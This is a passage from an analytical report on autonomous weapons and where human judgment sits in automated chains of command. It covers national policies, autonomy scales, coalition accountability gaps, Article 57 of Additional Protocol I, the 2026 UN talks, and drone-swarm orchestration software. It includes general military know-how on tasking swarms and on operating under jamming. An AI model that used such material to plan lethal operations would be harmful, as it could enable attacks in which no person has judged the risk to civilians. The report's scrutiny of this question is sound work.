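The definition of full autonomy is also narrow, much as Enemark found the British one to be. A drone that searches a marked area for bridging vehicles and destroys any it finds would be autonomous under the American directive. France could classify it as partially autonomous because it follows the rules command gave it, and Britain could call it a weapon with context-appropriate human involvement. Governments that promise to avoid fully autonomous weapons may therefore be promising different things.

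### Australia's missing standard

Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026. It requires AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles and have controls proportionate to its risks. It also confirms the duty to review new weapons and methods of warfare under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The policy does not tell a commander what to do with a machine's recommendation. A serving member describes this problem in a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. The article begins with a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The commander did not build the AI, cannot fully audit it, and has no published standard to apply. Work is under way on doctrine that might supply one.

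The article proposes a matrix that would set a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. This would improve on a general principle because commanders could look up the case at hand. The matrix leaves out rank, which comes in only through a suggested rule that a second person should approve some AI-recommended strikes. Each unit would decide how senior that person must be.

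Australia has been more explicit about the weapon's whole life. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that runs from legal rules and design through testing, training and limits on use to the evaluation of an attack afterwards. A mistake missed at one stage may be caught at another. But spreading control over many stages can also hide the fact that nobody made a decision when it mattered. Good design, testing and training would not settle whether the drones should fire when the fishermen appear.

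### What the scales measure

Policies that call for "appropriate" control leave room for a more exact measure, such as the scales of autonomy engineers have long used to rate machines. NATO had no definition of an autonomous weapon when JAPCC's *Future Unmanned System Technologies* proposed tiers of autonomy that NATO members could share. There were many earlier proposals of this kind, and the best known comes from work on undersea vehicles.

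Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published their ten levels in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. They were interested in how an operator at the surface and a computer could share a task. In simplified form, the levels are:

1. The person does the whole job and leaves the computer only to carry it out.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer sets out options and suggests one.
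4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it.
7. The computer does the job and then tells the person.
8. The computer does the job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the job and decides whether to tell the person.
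10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The list is useful because it distinguishes kinds of human control that the phrase "in the loop" groups together. If the person does not respond, an action that needs approval (level 5) does not happen, but one that the person can only veto (level 6) goes ahead. The upper levels also cover what the person learns afterwards, which matters to a commander who has to answer for the result.

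A single number says little about how hard the job was. A vacuum cleaner may work without supervision, but nobody would conclude that it is more capable than a supervised reconnaissance drone. A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to solve this with a framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, which it developed from 2003. ALFUS scores a machine on three axes:

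- **mission complexity**, such as how many subtasks there are and how closely they have to fit together;
- **environmental complexity**, such as terrain, weather, obstacles and enemy action;
- **human independence**, which falls as the machine needs more frequent or more demanding help from an operator.

A drone that follows a road across empty fields without a radio link would score high on independence and low on the other two axes. If it could do the same near the ford, among civilians and under enemy jamming, its environmental score would rise. ALFUS therefore rates what a machine can manage alone under given conditions. A commander would want to know this before delegating a task, but a high score is not enough to decide whether to delegate it.

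The five levels in STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling drones, describe how much of a drone's operation one control station can take over. People sometimes misread them as another scale of autonomy.

| Level | What the control station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly, through another station |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
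| 4 | Also control the drone's flight, except launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

These levels help allies share aircraft. An Italian team could point the camera at level 3 while a British crew flew the drone at level 4. But the levels describe a station's access to the aircraft's functions, so a station run by software would get the same number as one with a human crew. A level 5 station might therefore involve much human judgment or none.

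### Scoring the river

Sheridan and Verplank's scale works well for one drone and one operator. It works less well when machines command at the company and battalion levels and a colonel is the only human commander left in that part of the chain.

| Machine | What it does | Level by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion program | Proposes to defend the ford in strength, and goes ahead once the colonel approves | 5 |
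| Company program | Orders attacks on bridging vehicles after giving the colonel five minutes to object | 6 |
| Drones | Attack the vehicles they find and report each strike | 7 |

No single score sensibly describes the whole brigade. The average, 6, fits the company program but not the plan or the strikes. An official could quote the lowest score to describe a force that acts only with human approval, and a critic could quote the highest to describe one that attacks first and reports afterwards.

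Another difficulty is that the scale assumes the machine reports to a person. Here the drones report to the company program, which has replaced the captain. If that program chooses which reports to forward, the colonel hears about a strike only when the program forwards the report. For the colonel, the drones have moved from level 7 to level 9, although the drones themselves have not changed.

The decisions also depend on one another. Once the colonel approves the battalion's plan, the brigade's artillery and reserves begin moving south. An hour later the company program proposes attacks at the ford, and the colonel has five minutes to object. A veto might now leave the crossing undefended, with the rest of the brigade in the wrong place. The veto still counts as level 6 on the scale, but the earlier approval has made it much riskier to use.

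In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the approach by proposing that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Such ratings would show that the intelligence captain near Bakhmut made the request himself while software did most of the analysis. Each profile covers one machine. A user could draw up a profile for every echelon, but someone would still have to work out how a choice at the battalion limits the choices left to the colonel.

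### The Defense Science Board's alternative

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a similar view of scales in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed the department's many studies of levels of autonomy and found them of little help in designing systems. It thought the studies focused too much on the computer and too little on how computer and operator work together. They also implied that a machine has one fixed level of autonomy for a whole mission, whereas a drone might fly itself to the river, hand control to an operator to examine the ford, and then fly itself home.

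The board advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy and to decide explicitly which cognitive functions a person performs and which a computer performs. Its framework has three views of this division. The first sorts functions by "cognitive echelon", from the people who fly a vehicle or work its sensors, through a section leader, to a mission commander. The second shows how the division may change between phases of a mission. The third covers the trade-offs of a given division, such as between performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises.

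This suits the river case much better than a scale does. A designer would have to write down who decides where to fight, who assigns vehicles to drones and who judges what a drone has found, at each stage of planning, approach and attack. In the brigade above, the entries for the company and the drones during the attack would both be "machine". The chart would show that no person below the colonel could notice the fishermen.

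The board wrote its framework for unmanned vehicles and their crews, so its echelons end roughly where an army's middle levels begin. An army would need to add the company, battalion and brigade, and show what each passes to the next. As a design aid, the framework can show that two successive levels have no human in them, but it does not prohibit this. JSP 936 adopts part of the same approach by requiring British projects to analyse how functions are divided, and it too lets them decide the division.

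### Several policies in one chain of command

The American directive appears in the comparison for reference.

| Framework | Who must judge | At what moment | Is planning software covered? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021, and strategy revised 2024 | Unspecified, though human responsibility must be clear | Throughout development and use | Yes, as AI | Political commitment |
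| NATO autonomy plan, 2022 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Only as part of an autonomous system | Sets aims for allies |
| British policy, 2022 | Decided case by case | During an attack, or earlier by setting limits | By its general AI principles, but not by its rule on weapons | Ministry policy |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Whoever the project names | In each agreed context of use | Yes, by name | Binds the ministry, with room for tailoring |
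| French committee, 2021 | Military command, at no stated rank | Before assigning the weapon its task | No, the opinion concerns weapons | Advisory |
| Australian policy, 2026 | No operational standard yet | Legal review before use, with no standard for the attack itself | Yes, in general terms | Department policy |
| US directive, 2023 | Commanders and operators | The design must allow judgment over the use of force | Mostly not | Binds the department |

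NATO forces are usually multinational. Janes reports that the British-led Allied Rapid Reaction Corps will combine two British divisions with Italian and Canadian forces. It also reports that the British Army plans to link reconnaissance and strikes at every level "from the battalion to the corps". *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a network meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, with better cooperation within NATO as one of its benefits. As allies connect these systems more closely, one country's software will more often propose targets for another country's weapons.

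The article on The Cove illustrates this with a scenario. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner's AI, based on sixteen hours of work by the partner's intelligence cell. An Australian legal officer is on one radio and the partner's is on another. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, gets an answer, and authorises the strike within the ninety seconds available. The strike goes well, but the commander has had to invent the procedure. According to The Cove, Australians deployed with partners follow in practice whatever standard the partner has built into the tool, although they remain answerable under Australian law.

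Before Britain uses AI developed by another country, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. That may be hard with a partner's classified model, and harder still if the partner updates it during a campaign. The UK Ministry of Defence describes ethical and technical interoperability with partners as "a live discussion". Dependence on American technology adds to the difficulty. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) note in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain will continue to rely on this technology, and that it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September 2026.

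The most serious risk for a coalition is that every member follows its own rules and still no person makes an important decision. For example, a British colonel might command the brigade at the river, with an American battalion that uses a machine planner and with French drones. The British can point to human involvement because the colonel has set limits and approved a general plan to hold the river. The Americans may have had no reason to send the planner for senior review, because it is not a weapon. The French can argue that command assessed the situation, if they accept that a foreign colonel's assessment counts. The planner then moves the defence from the bridge to the ford, which is within the colonel's limits but a kilometre from a neutral border. No person chose to fight there, yet each government can name a human in another country's part of the chain.

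One remedy would be to apply the strictest member's rule to everyone. This is simple and protects that member from taking part in attacks it would not have allowed. But it would also slow the whole force to that member's pace and give commanders under pressure a reason to send urgent attacks to whichever ally has the loosest rule.

Allies have more often let each country answer for its own forces. In past air campaigns, national officers known as red-card holders could refuse to let their country's aircraft attack a particular target. This lets countries keep their own standards without having to agree on common ones. But it depends on an officer seeing the target in time, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, recommends changing how armed forces delegate authority so that they can attack faster and on a larger scale. A red-card holder who has one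 minute to check forty machine-generated tasks can approve or refuse them all, but can hardly judge each one.

Either remedy works only if the receiving country knows what people have already decided. An order passed from one country's forces to another's would need to state who approved it, what that person considered, and which choices the machines below may still make. Britain already requires its projects to record something similar for each agreed context of use. If allies attached such a statement to live orders, the French drone unit could see that no person had chosen the ford and ask the colonel before it attacked.

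## The case for a human decision in every attack

The strictest position is that a person close to the fighting must judge each attack before it happens. Machines may find targets, rank them and steer weapons towards them, but no automated level of command may come between the last human decision and the target. A colonel's approval of a general plan would not be enough if machines then chose what to strike, because the colonel would not have considered the particular targets or the people near them.

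### What its supporters ask for

Few organisations hold this view in its pure form. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, comes close, but it seeks to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two rules in particular. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that react to the presence of people, or whose target profile represents people. (A target profile is the general pattern, such as a vehicle's shape or radar signature, that sensor readings must match before the weapon strikes.) The other would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target than a civilian bus, which may be one while it carries troops but be full of civilians by the time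 a weapon reaches it.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban weapons that select targets without "meaningful human control", prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and require such control over all other autonomous weapons. The group prefers "control" to the American word "judgment" because control includes the physical ability to act on a judgment. The Pentagon deleted several references to control when it revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, and an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment.

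*Operationalising human control*, published on Grounded Curiosity, an Australian site for military professionals, argues that the user must have control at the point of use, including during a specific attack, and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace this. British policy accepts limits set beforehand as human involvement, so it would often not meet this requirement.

Some AI companies also refuse certain uses of their models for now. In its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical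 to national defence. OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month, also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

A company that refuses a military use because its models are unreliable could drop that refusal once the models improve, and it can change its terms at any time. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore calls on Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in the use of lethal force. The group considers the spread of modern AI into many more military settings a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

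### A Ranger platoon in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses a wrong decision of his own to argue for a human decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

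Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He would still not let a machine decide, because in his view close ground combat depends on reading intent and context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks software that compares pixels with learned patterns cannot understand the difference. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter and fewer civilians.

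The story is better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy. Several trained people agreed and were wrong, so another human approval would probably not have prevented the mistake. Ramos also decided from other people's reports rather than his own view of the target, as platoon leaders normally do. The human decision did provide someone who knew immediately what he had authorised and could explain it and answer for it. Ramos's claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in such fighting is harder to assess, because it covers all future machines as well as current ones.

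### The legal argument

The legal argument relies mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

1. **The duties belong to people.** Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reasons that states are abstract entities, so only human commanders and combatants can fulfil these duties.
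2. **Those people must check the target and limit the harm.** They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible.
3. **They must weigh that harm against the military gain.** They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality. It has no fixed exchange rate between lives and advantage, and both can change within minutes.
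4. **The duty continues after the launch.** Someone must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
5. **A person who knows the current situation must therefore judge each attack.**

The first four steps follow the treaty closely. The fifth goes beyond it, because it depends on how much fighting counts as one attack. A colonel might set limits the evening before drones defend a river. If every drone strike is a separate attack, the colonel has not judged any of them, but if the whole defence is one attack, the colonel has arguably judged it and the machines are carrying it out.

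State practice gives some support to the broader reading. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the whole attack, not its isolated parts. But these declarations concern only the military advantage side of the proportionality test, and they do not establish that a single decision covers strikes in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The case for a fresh human judgment is therefore weak for a strike a few seconds after a person has looked at the target, and it grows stronger as the machines' task covers more time, ground and civilians.

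Article 57 also mentions those who "plan", so it is relevant when software does the planning. An officer who signs a plan written by software must still verify the targets as far as is feasible, and may be unable to do so without knowing how the software chose them. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it does not settle how closely that officer must check the software's work.

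The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so for American forces the argument has to rest on customary law, which has similar rules on precautions and proportionality.

### Whether the law fixes a rank

When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it tried to limit these duties to commanders at or above a certain level by declaring that Article 57(2) was "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". The government worried that the phrase about planning and deciding would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally fell to senior ones. This mattered because a breach of Article 57 can be a grave breach of the protocol, for which a court can try an individual.

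Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, feared that the Swiss reservation considerably narrowed the group of people Article 57 was meant to bind. According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which she cites, a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where even junior officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. No other party formally objected to the reservation, and one Swiss legal writer defended it as fully justified.

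Switzerland withdrew its reservations on 17 June 2005, according to the updated text of Gaudreau's article. The World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database is consistent with this, as its Swiss entry now contains only a declaration about an international fact-finding commission.

Britain's statement, which remains on the WIPO list, instead addresses Article 57(2)(b), the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The treaty doesn't specify who holds this duty, but Britain understands it to extend only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. That could mean a corporal at a control screen or a general on the telephone, depending on who can actually stop the weapon.

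Under the British reading, the duty to cancel an attack might bind nobody when units are automated. If drones fly without a radio link and machines run the company above them, perhaps nobody has the practical possibility of stopping a strike. A supporter of human decisions could answer that the commander who chose such drones still had a duty to choose suitable means of attack. But that duty applies before launch, so it does not cover fishermen who arrive later.

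Britain did specify seniority in its declaration on Article 56, which protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It undertook to attack them directly only with authorisation "at a high level of command". States can therefore write a level of command into their commitments when they want to. For ordinary attacks, the law assigns duties according to what people do, whatever their rank. Neither Article 57 nor Directive 3000.09 clearly requires an army that replaces a captain with a machine to put the captain back. The duties fall on the people who still plan and decide, who may be further away and know less.

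### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Supporters also worry about what happens after an unlawful attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes. The prosecution must show that a commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Article 86 of Protocol I and Article 28 of the statute of the International Criminal Court contain versions of this rule.

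The doctrine of command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime. If a human captain orders drones to fire on soldiers who are plainly surrendering, the captain has committed a war crime, and a colonel who knows of the order and does nothing may be guilty as well. If a program running the company issues the same order, there is no captain with a guilty mind, so there may be no underlying crime for the colonel to answer for.

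Prosecutors could instead treat the colonel as the person who used the weapon, but they would usually have to prove that the colonel intended the unlawful result or knew it would follow. A colonel who carelessly trusted software that had worked well in exercises would probably avoid a war crime conviction. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) mentions earlier Human Rights Watch warnings about such gaps in accountability.

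The gap is real but limited. A military court could still punish the colonel for negligence or neglect of duty, and the state can owe compensation. A human captain would not always ensure a conviction either, since an honest mistake under fire like Ramos's is not normally a war crime. The army also loses a safeguard before the attack, because human subordinates have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A program will refuse one only if its designers foresaw the situation and built it to refuse.

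### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes them calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". The UN General Assembly then passed a resolution on the subject, with 152 states in favour.

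By July 2026 a group of government experts had a detailed draft. According to the ICRC, it would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgment and control, with four specific measures to put this into practice, and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

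The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the two countries weakened the experts' report in September and then the proposals at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. A clear majority at the conference had at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

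The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is done. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. According to ICRC (2026), Spoljaric told the UN Security Council three days after the conference that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

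For now, the view that every attack needs a human decision has to rely on Article 57, national policies and customary law. A treaty might not settle which level of command must decide, either. The provisions that the ICRC singled out as essential in the July draft don't mention a level of command, so a state could have accepted them and still argued that a colonel's judgment was enough.

### Speed, jamming and swarms

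The most familiar objection is that some attacks, such as a missile salvo against a ship, leave no time for a person to decide. Most supporters make an exception for such cases, and Human Rights Watch accepts that special treatment may be legitimate for defence against time-critical or saturation attacks when the targets are objects rather than people. The ICRC points out that armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons, generally using them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

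An exception is harder to justify for attacks that an army starts itself, since the attacker usually has some choice about when to strike. But a target may be exposed only briefly, and an enemy whose machines do not wait for approval may fire first. Grounded Curiosity answers that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. This would preserve judgment, but supporters should admit that it could lead to lost battles and the deaths of their own soldiers. The extent of these losses would depend on how often a few seconds decide a fight, which will vary with the weapon and the terrain.

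Jamming creates a related problem, because an operator cannot approve a strike over a dead radio link. The UN panel that reported on the Kargu-2 drones in Libya described a "fire, forget and find" capability, a phrase that appears in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. If jamming affects only the last part of the flight, a person can select a vehicle while the link still works, and the drone can then follow it through the jamming by itself. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. If the enemy jams the whole area, the strict view would require the army to use another weapon, such as a drone guided through a fibre-optic cable, or to give up the attack.

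With swarms, the difficulty is the number of decisions. If an operator needs thirty seconds to judge a target, forty targets take one person twenty minutes and four people five minutes. An army can recover some speed by adding operators, but it loses part of the saving in personnel that made swarms attractive. Adding operators is no longer enough when hundreds of drones attack at once. The defender would then have to rely on the exception for saturation attacks, which should not be hard to justify if the incoming drones carry no people.

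In a U.S. Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process. This approach covers planning, which a rule about the final approval can miss. But like Australia's "system of control", it may still allow attacks in which nobody decided about the people actually at the target.

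### Human error under fire

Critics also doubt that human judgment is good enough to deserve this protection. Heller (2023) argues that objections to autonomous weapons rest on an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they misidentify people. David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons used by experienced operators can improve compliance with the laws of war, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

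If machines proved better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, accuracy would be a reason to let machines decide, and an army that still insisted on human judgment would be accepting avoidable civilian deaths. Supporters of a human decision can reply that every drone with the same software may repeat an error before anyone notices, whereas a platoon leader's mistake is mostly confined to one platoon. They can also have software warn the person who decides, as Ramos would. This helps only if the person weighs the warning, which automation bias may prevent.

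Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic give a different reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They argue that giving a machine a role that people had understood to rest on human judgment needs moral scrutiny in its own right, whether or not machines decide as humans do. Better sensors would not answer this objection, but it will persuade mainly those who already think it matters who decides to kill, and not only how many people die.

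### The view applied to the river

Under the strict view, a person in the brigade's drone team would decide on each strike. That person could see the civilians fishing at the ford and hold fire, or notice that half the column was trying to surrender. Nobody else in the chain of command is as likely to notice either in time.

The operator would know less about military advantage, the other side of the proportionality test. The value of destroying a bridging vehicle depends on whether its loss would halt the column, which the captain or the battalion's staff would normally know. If machines run the company and the battalion, they would have to give the operator this information, the limit about the neutral border, and enough time to use both.

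A rule that reserves only the last decision for a person would also leave those machines in command. If the battalion's program moved the defence to the ford, the operator could refuse individual strikes but could not choose to fight elsewhere. Supporters who take the word "plan" in Article 57 seriously would want a person to make that choice as well. Their view would require at least two human decisions, one about where to fight and another about each strike.

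The ICRC's proposals would give a more mixed result. At the northern bridge, with no civilians nearby and an operator watching, drones might be allowed to hunt on their own for bridging vehicles, which are military by nature. At the ford, the same drones could not safely work that way among the people fishing. The brigade would therefore need enough trained operators on duty to take over every strike as soon as the fighting moved south.

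## The case for human judgment at the commander who sets the mission

An army that cannot provide an operator for every strike could rely on the judgment of the commander who sends the machines out. That commander decides what kind of target they may attack, in which area, for how long and within what limits. Supporters of this view think the commander has already exercised the judgment that matters in giving the order, before the machines leave, so machines may fill every level below.

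### Delegation, jamming and time to think

Commanders have never approved every shot. A colonel who tells a battalion to hold a river doesn't choose which vehicles its soldiers fire at, and under mission command that restraint is considered good practice. Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) quotes Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that sells swarm software, who compares a swarm's task to a "kill box". Whoever assigns ten drones to find and strike tanks in a marked area must make sure that no civilians are there, as with artillery. His comparison leaves out that a shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where the gunner aimed it, while drones can search for much longer and choose among whatever they find.

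Jamming strengthens the argument because, without a radio link, humans must make their last decision at or before launch, whatever the rules require. Supporters would rather leave that decision to a colonel who knows the operation's purpose and has had an afternoon to study the map and consult a lawyer than to a tired operator with a few seconds. The colonel has the time and the authority to decide otherwise. The view is weakest on information, the remaining condition for human judgment, because what the colonel knows in the evening goes out of date overnight.

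This view allows commanders to give machines more freedom in some places than in others. *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), a monograph by a U.S. Army major, proposed the word "grip" for the relationship between commanders and AI, and argued that mission command theory should let commanders move between forms of grip. For example, a colonel might control drones tightly near a village and loosely over an empty riverbank.

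### From an order to a fleet of vehicles

The U.S. Army has been interested in this for some time. Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey (2017), in *Mission Command on Semi-Automatic*, set out three ways of commanding a machine, drawn from work at an Army research centre:

- **Command by directive.** One person steers one machine with a joystick, as with a bomb-disposal robot.
- **Command by plan.** People give the machine instructions such as points to reach on a map, and the software finds a way there around obstacles.
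- **Command by intent.** A person gives only the objective, such as to patrol and secure an area, and the software works out what that involves.

At the time, the centre had explored route planning for reconnaissance vehicles, which is command by plan. Command by intent was still an ambition. Hennig and colleagues insisted that a human commander would make the final decision on a course of action.

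In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a battlefield commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" (DIU 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose autonomous warfare group co-sponsored the prize, wanted people to command the vehicles in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

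Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) gives a sample order from the guidance to companies. The vehicles are to hold position, save battery and await further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out such an order, an orchestrator would have to take roughly these steps:

1. **Interpret the words.** "Threat" needs a meaning that sensors can detect, such as an armoured vehicle or a person with a weapon.
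2. **Divide the order into tasks.** Some vehicles must watch the line, and others must be ready to respond.
3. **Allocate the tasks** according to each vehicle's position, battery and payload.
4. **Plan routes and timing** so that the vehicles don't collide or leave part of the line unwatched.
5. **Set engagement rules for each vehicle**, including how certain it must be about a target and whether it must ask before firing.
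6. **Revise all of this** as vehicles break down or new information arrives.

The person who gave the order specified very little of this. The sample order doesn't even specify whether the vehicles may shoot at a threat that crosses the line. Unless another order does, the software has to choose or request a decision.

A demonstration by the American company Scout AI shows the whole sequence. In company footage described by NextGen Defense, Scout AI's Fury software confirmed a human order and sent ground vehicles to hidden positions, from which drones launched to search for the target. One drone attacked while another kept watch and produced a report. The footage shows how the system is meant to work, but a company's own video is poor evidence of how often the software misreads orders.

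DIU's guidance also requires the software to keep working when communications come and go, and to show operators how much contact they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". The Pentagon evidently expects commanders to lose control at times and wants them to know when this happens. The programme has since moved forward. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) cites a departmental statement of 19 November that the results will become public only when the challenge ends. The article quotes Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, who also co-signed the memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent obtained.

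DIU's prize announcement refers to a commander's intent, but Breaking Defense reports that an ordinary service member without special training should be able to direct a whole group of vehicles, so the person who sets the mission could be a sergeant. Supporters of keeping judgment at this level trust the mission-setter because that person understands the wider purpose and has had time to think. A sergeant talking to a fleet under fire may have neither advantage.

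### Who releases the weapons now

Ukraine offers the most relevant experience, although on a modest scale. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes most of today's swarms as one operator controlling several platforms, and finds that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Swarmer reports that its software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Both statements can be true, because a mission need not involve many drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays one officer's account that his unit typically flies three drones at a time with a planner, an operator and a navigator, and would otherwise need nine people.

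In ordinary Ukrainian practice, a person close to the fighting still releases the weapon. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* follows the commander of a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, who orders a strike on a vehicle about twenty kilometres from the launch point. The radio link is patchy, but the drone stays locked on to the target. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, drones of this kind fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. The Hryfon Zakhid app changes how targets are assigned, which is a separate decision from releasing the weapon. In *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*, Mukhina (2026) describes one operator with a tablet sending targets to several drone crews.

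Swarm software gives the machines somewhat more to do. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes how a Swarmer operator marks a search area and orders the attack once the drones have located the target. The drones then determine which drone strikes first and when. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes a British trial in Wales in which eight drones found a simulated armoured column and waited for an operator's permission to attack it.

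The Pentagon's first Swarm Forge experiment, in January 2026, shows how a description can obscure the human role. The narrator of the official video said a lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

| System | Last human decision before the strike | Who makes it | What the machines settle |
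|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia Brigade drones | Attack this vehicle | Commander of a drone unit | The final approach |
| Swarmer's software | Attack the target the drones have located | Operator in a small crew | Order and timing of the strikes |
| British trial | Attack the column the drones have found | Operator | Search and coordination |
| Swarm Forge | Attack these three simulated tanks | Operator | Coordination of the strikes |
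| Reported Ukrainian test, 2024 | Launch the drones | Not reported | Search, choice of target and attack |

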